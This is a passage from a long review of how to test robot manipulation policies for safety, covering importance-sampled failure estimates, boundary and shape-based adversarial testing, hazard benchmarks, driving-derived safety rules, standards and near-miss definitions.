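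The last column overstates the predictor's contribution because it includes the effects of extra training and of the gate. In the walking experiment, a change in the gate's threshold accounts for almost half of the reduction. ManiSkill gives the clearest evidence for the choice of data because the specialist acted all the time there. After 12 rounds of training, it failed 2.34% of the time with risk-guided data and 3.36% with random data. On LIBERO, the advantage over random data with a gate is 0.28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.67. On the real arm, it is 4.81 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.90. The comparison also leaves out work the guided method required, such as running rollouts from 40,000 scenes to train the LIBERO predictor.

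### Why more failures may not give a better estimate

Evaluation has a different purpose from training. A tester wants to know how often the policy fails in use, and a set of hard tests exaggerates that rate. Importance sampling corrects the exaggeration by giving each failure its weight w(s) = P(s)/q(s). If yᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimate from N tests is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w(sᵢ) yᵢ.

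Suppose scenario s occurs with probability P(s) in deployment and is chosen for testing with probability q(s), and each failure is weighted by P(s)/q(s). If the robot fails in that scenario with probability f(s), the scenario adds q(s) · [P(s)/q(s)] · f(s) = P(s)f(s) to the estimate on average, which is its share of the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore correct on average as long as q gives every possible scenario some chance of being chosen. An uncalibrated risk score does not bias the estimate, because the weights use only P and q, which are known. A poor score makes individual estimates vary more around the true rate.

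Suppose 99% of scenarios are easy and the policy fails 0.1% of them, while 1% are hard and it fails 20% of those. The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%. The table shows what a tester can expect from 1,000 tests. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Share of hard tests | Expected failures | Weight of an easy failure | Weight of a hard failure | Standard error |
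|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform sampling) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 points |
| 50% | 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 points |
| 12.5% | 26 | 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 points |

The even split finds over thirty times as many failures as uniform sampling but is only slightly more precise. Almost all of these failures occur in hard scenarios, and each adds 0.002 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Together they give a very accurate estimate of the 0.2 points that hard scenarios contribute to the true rate. The remaining third of the true rate comes from easy scenarios, where 500 tests produce half a failure on average. The overall estimate is about 0.2% if no easy scenario fails and about 0.4% if one does.

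A better plan keeps more easy tests. If group k has target share P_k, failure probability f_k and test share q_k, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · [Σ P_k² f_k / q_k − (true rate)²].

The variance of the estimate is smallest when q_k is proportional to P_k√f_k. That product is 0.0313 for the easy group and 0.0045 for the hard one, so about 12.5% of the tests should be hard. Uniform sampling would need roughly 2,350 tests to match the precision this plan achieves with 1,000. The saving is useful, but much smaller than you would expect from the increase in failures.

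He and colleagues used weighted tests for the walking robot and the real arm, and ordinary failure counts for the other three experiments. The walking robot's original policy failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 weighted runs. At its estimated failure rate, the same number of uniformly sampled runs would produce about 43 failures. On the real arm, 50 weighted trials put the original policy's failure rate between 6.2% and 16.7% with 95% confidence. By the usual approximation, an interval this narrow would take about 140 uniform trials. This comparison is rough because a few of the 50 trials account for much of the total weight.

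A standard error does not guarantee that the true rate lies below a given limit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a guarantee for a mixed proposal. If a share α of the tests comes from a failure-prone region and the rest from the target distribution, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

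Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. In a simulated test of a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true rate faster than the standard one for unweighted tests. It can be loose when there are few tests. With typical results from the 12.5% plan above, 1,000 tests give an upper limit of about 1.6% at 95% confidence, while three failures in 1,000 uniform tests already give about 0.8%.

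### Unknown frequencies in real use

All these estimates depend on P(s), and nobody has measured how often household robots meet particular arrangements of cups and cutlery. He and colleagues mostly treat their candidates as equally likely. Their walking robot's failure rate of 0.0147% therefore applies to bumps drawn uniformly from a grid, and might be quite different on real floors. In the worked example, if hard scenarios made up 2% of real use instead of 1%, the failure rate would be 0.498% instead of 0.299%. That difference is larger than the standard error of any of the three plans.

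In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) account for this uncertainty when choosing between policies for legged robots. They argue that neither closely matched nor adversarial simulations reliably predict real performance. They therefore calculate the worst average performance over all distributions ρ close enough to the simulated distribution q that Σρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k. If q is the worked example's mix, raising the share of hard scenarios from 1% to 2% requires a k of about 0.01. The tester still has to choose k, but can see how quickly the failure rate rises as the assumed frequencies change.

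### Testing near the boundary

A tester learns little from a failure that was almost certain, such as another drop by a robot that almost always drops heavy, slippery objects. The result is least certain where the policy succeeds about half the time, so tests there help most in locating the boundary between conditions that the policy can and cannot handle. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates tests near that boundary for a simulated Franka arm that picks up and places objects under a hand-programmed controller.

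Each scenario has eight parameters, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. The first stage spreads 10,000 tests of a Franka arm evenly over the parameters' ranges, with another 10,000 on a different arm for comparison. Kim divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and finds those in which the Franka arm succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. The second stage runs 10,000 more Franka tests within these narrower ranges. The success rate rose from 33.3% in the first stage to 63.9% in the second.

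A statistical model fitted to the Franka results predicts failure from the parameters. Kim measures how well it predicts by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both stages. This is weak evidence that the placement of the extra tests helped. Kim also gives 0.754 as the result for 20,000 uniform tests, so it is unclear how the two-stage method compares with uniform testing when both use the same number of tests. The AUC also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which the second stage changed. Another weakness is that the method selects each parameter's range separately, although a friction and a mass that each give middling results may together make success very unlikely.

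The model can at least turn test results into an operating limit. For an object of mass m in kilograms, it predicts that the arm will succeed half the time when the friction coefficient is

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives a required friction of 0.43 at 0.1 kg and 0.82 at 1 kg, although Kim mistakenly gives 0.62 for the heavier object. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds the highest value tested.

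Boundary sampling works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. Kim also ran seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every scenario, including a version of GR00T that had completed 97.65% of its LIBERO tasks in another simulator. The hand-programmed controller completed all 68. These VLAs had no boundary to map, so the tester would first have to find out why they failed even the ordinary scenarios. All the tests took place in simulation, and Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka arm.

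### Searching for shapes that cause failure

Kim describes an object's shape only as a box, cylinder, sphere or irregular object. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search through shapes much more finely. They start from a 3D model of an object that the policy handles well. A person or a vision-language model selects some points on its surface to move, while others stay fixed, and software smoothly bends the rest to fit. The search runs the policy on many deformed versions in simulation, keeps those with the lowest success rates and alters them further. It trains no separate predictor because it uses the latest rollouts to choose which shapes to try next.

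When the vision-language model chose the points, the search reduced a grasping policy's success on 22 household objects by an average of 76.3% relative to the original shapes. Moving the same points randomly reduced success by 65.1%, so most of the effect came from deforming the objects at all. When Goel and colleagues limited how far the points could move on average, the search still reduced success by 58.3%. They found similar weaknesses in policies that open drawers and insert plugs.

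They then 3D-printed some of the deformed objects and tested them on real arms.

| Object and task | Success with original shape | Success with deformed shape | Trials per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, insertion | 90% | 22.5% and 55% (two shapes) | 40 |
| Mustard bottle, grasping | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Screwdriver, grasping | 90% | 35% | 20 |

In simulation, the two plug shapes had success rates of 25% and 45%, close to the real results. Further training in simulation on each shape raised the real success rates to 90% and 82.5%, while success with the original plug stayed between 85% and 95%. These results are good evidence that searching in simulation can find failures that also occur on real robots, at least for these objects.

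Choosing scenarios by predicted failure does not provide a failure rate. Nobody knows how often a robot will meet a plug of a particular shape, so there is no scenario probability, P(s), to calculate a weight from. Searches for failure can also return many versions of the same weakness, so some methods also reward diversity. The proposal that He and colleagues used for RoboTwin filled 5,000 places with only 2,574 different demonstrations.

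### Finding the decisive part of a task

Some moments in a test scenario matter more than others. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies these moments to rank policies without running them. Researchers often compare a policy's actions with those of a human expert in recorded demonstrations and calculate the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences. Long movements through free space dominate this average. Lifting a bottle slightly higher than the expert did makes no difference to the task, but a much smaller error during the grasp can make the robot drop the bottle.

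Huang and colleagues use an AI agent based on a vision-language model to find the decisive parts of a video. The agent scans the whole video, then examines more frames around the likely start and end of each part. It marks the parts in which the robot deliberately handles an object, positions something precisely near a target or does something visibly difficult or risky. It gets general instructions but no labeled examples of the task. The metric counts errors only within the marked parts. It also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would at run time and allows for small differences in timing.

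Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 with this metric and −0.61 with ordinary MSE, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. Restricting ordinary MSE to the marked intervals improved its correlation to −0.78. The results on real robots were less conclusive because each ranking covered only four policies, which random guessing would put in the right order one time in 24. The metric was also less reliable when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations.

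The metric ranks policies on existing recordings and does not choose scenarios. A tester could use the same intervals to decide when to push the arm, weaken the gripper or disturb a camera, but Huang and colleagues have not tested this use.

### Task failure is not harm

A robot can fail its task without hurting anyone by standing still, or complete it despite breaking a plate on the way to the sink. In the ManiSkill experiment, failure means only that the robot did not finish in time. Across both stages of RoboGate, timeouts made up 38.1% of the Franka arm's failures and collisions 20.4%. A predictor trained on such outcomes may lead testers to choose scenarios where the robot is harmlessly stuck. It would also give low scores to the unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues found in their kitchen simulations.

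The training procedure of He and colleagues could be used to predict harm instead of task failure by changing the labels. It needs only an outcome for each rollout, and "broke a force limit" or "spilled water on the laptop" would work as well as "did not finish". But someone would then have to define the harm and set the limits, so the labels would depend on a hand-made metric. The claim that no such metric is needed holds only for task success, which the benchmark has already defined. Serious harm is also rarer than failure, so there are fewer examples to learn from.

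A predictor of task failure can still help estimate harm if the tester records harm separately and applies the weights. The estimate remains correct on average because the weights depend on how the tester chose the scenarios, not on which outcome the tester counts. But if harm occurs mainly in scenarios with a low predicted chance of failure, the estimate will be less precise than one from uniform sampling.

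### Comparing policies with tests fitted to one of them

Tests chosen to target one policy's failures can make that policy look worse than another that fails just as often. Suppose policy A is the one in the worked example, and policy B has the same overall failure rate, 0.299%, but fails equally often in easy and hard scenarios. In 1,000 tests split evenly between easy and hard scenarios, A fails about 100 times and B about three times. Importance weights remove this bias, but while the even split makes A's estimate more precise, it raises B's standard error from 0.17 percentage points under uniform sampling to 0.24.

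Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, prove a more general limit on such tests. Their impossibility theorem compares two testing methods that can run the same scenarios but choose them in a different order or with different probabilities. It assumes a finite set of states and actions, no repeated runs, and a tester who knows nothing about the robot. This last assumption means that every possible rule for how the robot's state changes is equally likely. If f is one such rule and g is a particular sequence of m test results, then for any two methods T₁ and T₂

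Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂),

where each sum runs over all possible rules f. Averaged over every conceivable robot, neither method finds failures faster than the other.

A predictor trained on past rollouts would be useless if every combination of passes and failures were equally likely. With two scenarios, a robot can pass both, fail both, fail only the first or fail only the second. If these four outcomes are equally likely, half of all robots fail whichever scenario the tester runs first. Half of the robots that fail the first scenario pass the second, so the tester cannot use a failure in the first to predict the result of the second.

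Real robots fail in more regular ways than the theorem assumes. Heavy, slippery objects are usually harder to hold than light, rough ones, so past failures help predict failures in new scenarios. Weng and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly hold for their own example with cars, because physics and traffic rules limit what a car can do. The theorem therefore does not rule out learned predictors, but any advantage they have must come from regularities in the robots under test, and these may not carry over from one policy to another.

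In simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot, one walking controller was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, and another had a different weak side, so the best order of tests for one was a poor order for the other. In one state, the first controller withstood a sideways push of 20 N but fell after a push of 10 N. A tester who assumed that stronger pushes are always harder to withstand would have missed that failure.

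When two testing methods use different disturbances, Weng and colleagues propose comparing the states that each method leaves standing as safe. For each method, they look for a set of starting states from which the robot stays inside the set and avoids failure, except with a probability of at most ε. To confirm such a set with confidence 1 − β, the tester needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

consecutive runs that stay inside it. This is the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death, applied to runs instead of miles. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, N is 917. One method counts as more aggressive than another only if its safe set lies entirely within the other's. If each set contains states that the other lacks, neither method is more aggressive.

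This comparison can reveal differences that failure rates don't show. In the example with cars, a learned driving policy for the car in front caused the most crashes overall. But from one starting position, it changed lanes and braked too early, and the car behind stopped safely. A simpler policy waited longer from there and caused a crash. A car that passed the test with the highest failure rate could therefore still fail a test with a lower one.

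A tester can use the same sets to compare two manipulation policies, if both are tested with the same method. A policy whose safe set contains the other's is safer under that method. If neither set contains the other, the tester can see where each policy is weaker. The drawback, which Weng and colleagues note, is that the work grows steeply with the number of dimensions. Their Cassie example describes the robot's state by its speed and whether it is speeding up or slowing down, and the disturbance by two components of force. A kitchen scenario would need positions, shapes, weights and materials for every object within reach.

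## The case that the driving analogy fails

Even with a full description of the objects in a kitchen, including their positions, shapes, weights and materials, a tester may not be able to tell whether an action is dangerous. Gently handing over a knife does no harm if an adult cook takes it, but it may do serious harm if a toddler does. Manipulation also differs from driving in that homes have no rules about who must yield, stopping may not make a robot safer, and robots and their instructions vary more than cars and journeys do. Researchers have raised these points separately and mostly about robot safety in general, so using them to argue against criticality metrics is an inference.

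### The same motion can be safe or dangerous

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenes that require the same kind of motion but differ in its consequences. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot in one scene and into a power socket in the other. The benchmark has 51 hazardous tasks in seven categories, which range from fire and electric shock to the loss of property or privacy.

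In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no hazardous instructions, then tested them on the safe and hazardous versions of each task. They recorded whether the robot completed the task and whether it reached a "commit" stage, when the gripper or the object enters a region where completion is imminent, such as the space just above a pet's bowl. The table shows the results for π₀, the VLA with the highest average success rate.

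| Task | Safe version completed | Hazardous version completed | Safe version reached commit | Hazardous version reached commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an object into a slot or power socket | 47% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| Hand an object to a baby | 71% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Put something in a pet's bowl | 36% | 29% | 65% | 72% |
| Place an object on a stove | 45% | 46% | 72% | 79% |
| Microwave an egg | 18% | 7% | 35% | 11% |
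| Average of all ten tasks | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

The small gap between the averages suggests that the danger had little effect on π₀'s behavior. The egg task is an exception, perhaps because the policy avoided the dangerous action or just because its training data contained no eggs. Training on safe tasks also made the policies more dangerous. π₀'s completion rate on the task of putting a harmful item, such as medication, into a drinking glass rose from 0% of rollouts early in training to 34% by the end.

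The results were similar on a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and an unplugged power strip. Over 100 trials per instruction, π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot approaches the hazard and withdraws. This reduced hazardous completions to 0.4% and left safe completions about the same, at 47.4%.

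A purely kinematic metric, one that uses only positions and motion, can't distinguish the two rollouts in such a pair. If their positions and speeds match at every moment, they get the same score. The time to contact falls to zero both when the baby receives a toy and when it receives a knife. Adding contact force would not help if the robot is equally gentle in both cases. Chen and colleagues did not calculate such metrics. The motions in their pairs are comparable rather than identical, so real scores would differ slightly, but the differences would have little to do with the danger.

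Some harm also comes long after the motion has ended. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of certain physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. Their examples include leaving a blanket on a space heater and giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The blanket may catch fire an hour after a smooth rollout. They see the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, with semantic hazards depending more on context and taking longer to cause harm.

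The best reply is to multiply each score by a severity that depends on the object and the person. Suppose both handovers have a closeness score of 0.9. With a severity of 0.1 for the toy and 10 for the knife, the weighted scores are 0.09 and 9. The impact formula from Nguyen and colleagues already includes such a severity.

Multiplying closeness by severity is not enough, because some hazards involve no dangerous approach to anyone. A robot that drops a wedding ring into a trash bin may score zero for closeness to people, which makes the product zero however severe the loss is. The tester first has to decide that the distance between the ring and the bin is the one that matters. In HazardArena's commit stage, a person specifies the hazardous region for each task, and the software then checks whether the object is close enough to it. Geometry can therefore still measure how near the harm is,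 once somebody has identified the hazard.

Identifying hazards is hard to automate. A list of dangerous objects is not enough, because a phone is harmless on a table but a fire risk on a hot stove. HazardArena draws on more than 2,000 objects, which gives about four million pairings of a held object with a target, and the people in the room add further cases. A vision-language model could judge the pairings. Chen and colleagues had one, Qwen3-VL-32B, decide from an image and the instruction whether to stop the robot. On average across the seven categories, it caught 77% of hazardous cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, and rated throwing away valuables as low risk.

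In a separate comparison, the same model caught 92% of hazards from text alone but only 24% from images alone. It seems to have relied mainly on the instruction, so it could miss a danger that only the scene shows when the instruction sounds harmless. A newer model might do better. In test selection, a tester can also review the model's judgments before running anything, whereas a robot at work would have to act on them immediately.

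### Who has to yield

Driving metrics work partly because other road users follow rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a method that researchers at Mobileye and Intel developed for automated vehicles, makes this assumption explicit. Hasuo explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) that no car can guarantee its own safety against every possible behavior, because it cannot escape if vehicles close in on all sides. The method therefore assumes that everyone follows five principles: keep from hitting the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

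For each type of scenario, engineers turn the principles into a condition that the car can check immediately and a response that keeps it safe from then on. When one car follows another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if d is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's longest response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at a comfortable rate b, while the front car makes an emergency stop at B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

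Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 s for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, d is 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0, or about 34 m. In the earlier example, the front car travels at only 10 m/s, so d is about 53 m. The 30 m gap in that example is too short by this standard, although the rear car would need to brake at only 1.7 m/s² if the front car kept its speed.

Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has come to rest. A starting gap larger than d keeps the cars apart at both moments, so they never touch. This proof depends on the limit B on the front car's braking. If the front car could stop dead, as if it had hit a wall, the last term would disappear and two cars at 20 m/s would need 59 m between them, 25 m more than with the limit.

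Kitchens have no right-of-way rules like those for driving. If a person and a robot reach for the same drawer, no rule settles who should wait, and a toddler couldn't be expected to know one anyway. Workcells have training and set procedures, but their main safety formula, the protective separation distance, doesn't rely on them. It makes the robot alone responsible for preventing contact. This rule is clear, but it doesn't work for handovers.

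One possible reply is to learn the missing rules from people's behavior. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, did this for cars. They begin with a safety margin h, which is the smallest distance that two cars would reach over the next second if both held their speed and heading, minus 0.4 m. The margin may shrink, but no faster than αh, where α is a constant. Each of the two cars then has to satisfy

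(effect of its own action on the margin's rate of change) + ½(αh + r) ≥ γ,

where r is the rate at which the margin would change if neither car accelerated or turned. A positive γ gives a car more than half of the responsibility, and a negative one gives it less. The two values must add up to at least zero, so that together the cars do enough.

Suppose h is 2 m, α is 0.5 per second and r is −3 m/s. The bracket is then −2 m/s, so the cars must together improve the rate by 2 m/s. With equal shares, each contributes 1 m/s. If γ is 0.5 m/s for the rear car and −0.5 m/s for the front car, the rear car must contribute 1.5 m/s and the front car 0.5 m/s.

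Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from recordings of traffic in Boston by finding the largest shares of responsibility consistent with what the human drivers did. The network learned, for instance, to assign more responsibility to a following car than to the one in front. They then ran a simulated car in 120 scenarios with three different rules.

| Assumption about other drivers | Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
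|---|---|---|---|---|
| They may do the worst possible thing | 44.0% | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| They take an equal share of responsibility | 8.1% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| They take the learned share | 9.5% | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

The learned rule was as safe as the worst-case rule and allowed almost as much progress as equal sharing. But if the percentages are shares of scenarios, 0.83% is one scenario in 120 and 2.50% is three, so chance could easily explain the difference in safety. The network's data also included no pedestrians, and Cosner and colleagues leave interactions in crowds to future work. When they used the network to analyze two crashes, they called their interpretation of the results subjective.

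The method could in principle learn from recordings of people cooking together, but the reply is weaker for cooking than for driving. Boston drivers have a common highway code and have all passed a driving test, while two households may have opposite habits. Recordings of two adults would not show how a robot should behave around a child. A learned share also describes what people usually do, even when they should do something else.

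The lack of rules matters less for choosing tests than for assigning blame. A tester mainly needs to know which human behavior is reasonable to include, so that a robot doesn't fail because somebody threw themselves at it. Huck and colleagues handled this in their simulated workcell by starting with the action sequences that contained the fewest worker errors. Many manipulation hazards don't involve a second decision-maker. When a robot lets a glass slip, nobody else had a duty to prevent it, and the tester needs assumptions about friction instead of right of way.

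### When stopping does not help

In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe response typically ends with the car stopped. A stopped car can still be in the way, but it is usually less dangerous. If a robot freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over a gas flame, the oil keeps heating. A robot arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may leave the hand trapped.

Walking robots have a more basic problem, since many of them need power to stay upright. If a stiff humanoid 1.7 m tall topples, it can hit a person standing 1.7 m from its feet. That is farther than the 1.09 m separation distance in the earlier example, which assumed that a stopped robot stays where it is. Tech Briefs (2025) reports a talk by Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Wise said that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button.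 She also explained that the methods used for mobile warehouse robots do not transfer to humanoids, because those robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while the purpose of a humanoid is to touch things.

The standards for these robots are unfinished. The ISO proposal for a new standard noted that existing ones did not address the hazards of industrial mobile robots that balance actively. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged or wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It was a committee draft under review in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which describes the company's part in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put completion in mid-2028.

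The draft excludes robots in homes and the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Household robots come under ISO 13482, current edition 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots, including physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the replacement's final draft for approval on July 24, 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

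A tester can respond by looking for the best fallback in each situation instead of assuming that the robot should stop. The robot with the pan might put it down on a heatproof surface, and a humanoid that is losing power might lower itself to the floor while it still can. The reachability value already does this, because it considers every available action. The objection is therefore stronger against metrics that assume braking, such as required deceleration and the protective separation distance, than against measures of whether harm is still avoidable.

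The fallback then has to be tested. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group has called for stability metrics, test methods and standards for how humanoids should respond to a fall. A tester could also cut the power at chosen moments, such as when the robot is carrying a load down a step, and measure where it lands. This is more work than testing a car's brakes because the right fallback depends on the load, the robot's posture and who is nearby.

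### One threshold for many robots

Cars differ in weight and braking, but they all drive along roads, and a threshold such as one second to collision means roughly the same thing for each. Manipulation agents range from a small arm bolted to a table to a humanoid, and the same agent may get a new instruction every few minutes. Even within HazardArena, only the 10 cm distance that marks the start of an attempt is the same for every task. The commit stage requires a separate region for each of the ten tasks, such as a shell around a socket or the space above a trash bin.

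The instruction can also change what counts as harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and that a request to clean the kitchen includes an unspoken condition not to mix bleach with ammonia. The place also affects how much harm a mistake does. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. They note that these mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital, so a single limit on the error rate would not suit both.

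A good reply to the objection that robots' bodies differ is to keep one formula and measure its inputs for each robot. Suppose a hand will touch the gripper in 0.6 s. A robot that needs 0.2 s to stop has 0.4 s to spare, while one that needs 0.9 s will still be moving when the hand arrives. Both have the same time to contact, but comparing it with each robot's stopping time shows which one can stop first. Driving engineers do this too. Hasuo notes that the values in the formula for following distance depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications. Some requirements may also apply to every kind of robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, so far only a working draft, is meant to set out those common to service and industrial robots.

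The reply works less well for differences between tasks. A tester can measure a robot's stopping time once and use it everywhere, but limits on tilt or force depend on the object and the instruction. This is manageable for a factory robot with three fixed tasks. A household robot that accepts any spoken request would need some automatic way to set limits, which would mean relying again on the unreliable judgments of vision-language models.

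### Testing as grounds for a safety claim

Even with better metrics, it would remain unclear how much a set of passed tests proves. At a conference on automated vehicles in June 2026, Philip Koopman, an emeritus faculty member at Carnegie Mellon University, described a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He argued that anyone who builds AI that acts in the physical world needs a basic knowledge of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction, and that legal liability matters too. His main example was the robotaxi, so his criticism of relying too much on tests applies to driving as much as to household robots. It gives no reason to think that driving metrics fail when engineers apply them to robots.

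A panel at the SAE World Congress, a conference for vehicle engineers, reached a similar view. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper on the discussion, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can list every scenario in advance when the surroundings keep changing. To build confidence in a system, they recommend combining scenario tests and simulation with data from real operation, redundant components, monitoring while the system runs, fallback strategies and clear operating limits. For a robot, the limits might specify the layout of the workspace, the types of object and how close people may come. They also want companies to keep evaluating a system after its release, especially after retraining its models.

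Li and colleagues also warn against treating compliance with rules as proof of safety. A car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, so they favor an explicit ranking of rules in which safety can override the others. Such a ranking could also help in the earlier example of a robot that must either spill a bowl of soup or hit an obstacle. A metric can show that both margins are negative, but the robot's designers have to decide which violation is worse. The panel treats the core problem as similar for vehicles and robots, which is some evidence that the analogy does not fail altogether.

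Sinha and colleagues argue that the safety case for a robot that can do many different tasks must rely heavily on evaluation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Testing such robots in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive, so most of the evidence has to come from simulators, learned world models and benchmarks that test a model's answers to questions about hazards. A smaller number of real trials would then show how far to trust these results, and the statistical analysis would have to combine both kinds of evidence properly.

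They would also evaluate systems continuously instead of once before release, as is done in automated driving. They want metrics that separate failures by severity, so that a robot that drops 20 socks no longer gets the same score as one that drops 19 socks and a kettle of boiling water. Like Koopman and the panel, they do not think evaluation alone is enough. They would build safety into every stage of development, from the training data to the hardware. Hardware matters because a robot that cannot smell will not detect that the milk it serves has spoiled.

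## What should count as a near miss

A kettle that almost falls leaves no damage to count, so testers who want to learn from such events must first define a near miss. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines an accident as an event that results in injury or ill health, and a near miss as an event that causes no harm but could have caused injury or ill health. The guide uses a third term, "undesired circumstance", for conditions that could lead to harm but have not yet caused an accident or near miss, such as untrained nurses handling heavy patients.

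The international standard ISO 45001 defines a near miss in much the same way, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. Some researchers also count unsafe acts and conditions as near misses, most of which HSE would call undesired circumstances.

These definitions suit an investigator who hears about one event and asks what went wrong. They contain no distance, time or force, so software can't apply them to thousands of rollouts. Read literally, they also cover too much, since a robot slicing bread could always injure somebody. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, avoids this problem by requiring an active risk in every task. The robot must be able to reach its goal both safely and unsafely, so a hazardous object in the scene is not enough. Peng and colleagues similarly do not blame a policy if the scene breaks a rule before the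 robot has touched anything.

### The robot that brought down a crane

Even a dramatic event can be hard to classify. In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall that weighs 47 kg, thrashing while it hung from a crane during a test by REK, a US company that stages robot fights. The crane crashed to the ground and narrowly missed the technicians. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, because the team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody had independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

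This was a near miss by HSE's definition, because it injured nobody. It was also a loss for REK, which had to pay for repairs. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the event as an incident, lists economic harm and refers to its "near-miss nature".

Two other Unitree cases have the same "AI incident" label. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that in the spring of 2025, an H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory lashed out, and engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. OECD's entry for that case, *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), nevertheless lists physical injury among the harms. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a smaller model did hurt someone in December. A tester who counted these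 labels would give the kick and the two narrow escapes equal weight.

### One mug of coffee under several measures

Traffic researchers wanted a definition of a near miss that they could measure. Hayward (1972) proposed time to collision in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, and *AgentDrive* still uses it, with a threshold of 1.0 s. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) instead counts an event as a near-crash only if the driver made a rapid evasive maneuver, so it would exclude events in which the driver never noticed the danger.

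Suppose a robot carries a mug of hot coffee at 0.5 m/s towards a child's still hand, 0.15 m away. The coffee spills if the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s². The robot stops in time. Elsewhere on its route, it tilts the mug by 13°, when the limit is 15°. It completes the route without touching anyone or spilling any coffee.

At constant speed, the mug would have reached the hand in 0.3 s. To stop within the gap, the robot had to brake at 0.83 m/s² or more, which would be gentle for a car but is 83% of the 1 m/s² limit for the coffee. Braking at that limit, the robot stops in 0.125 m, with the mug 2.5 cm from the hand. The tilt margin is 2°.

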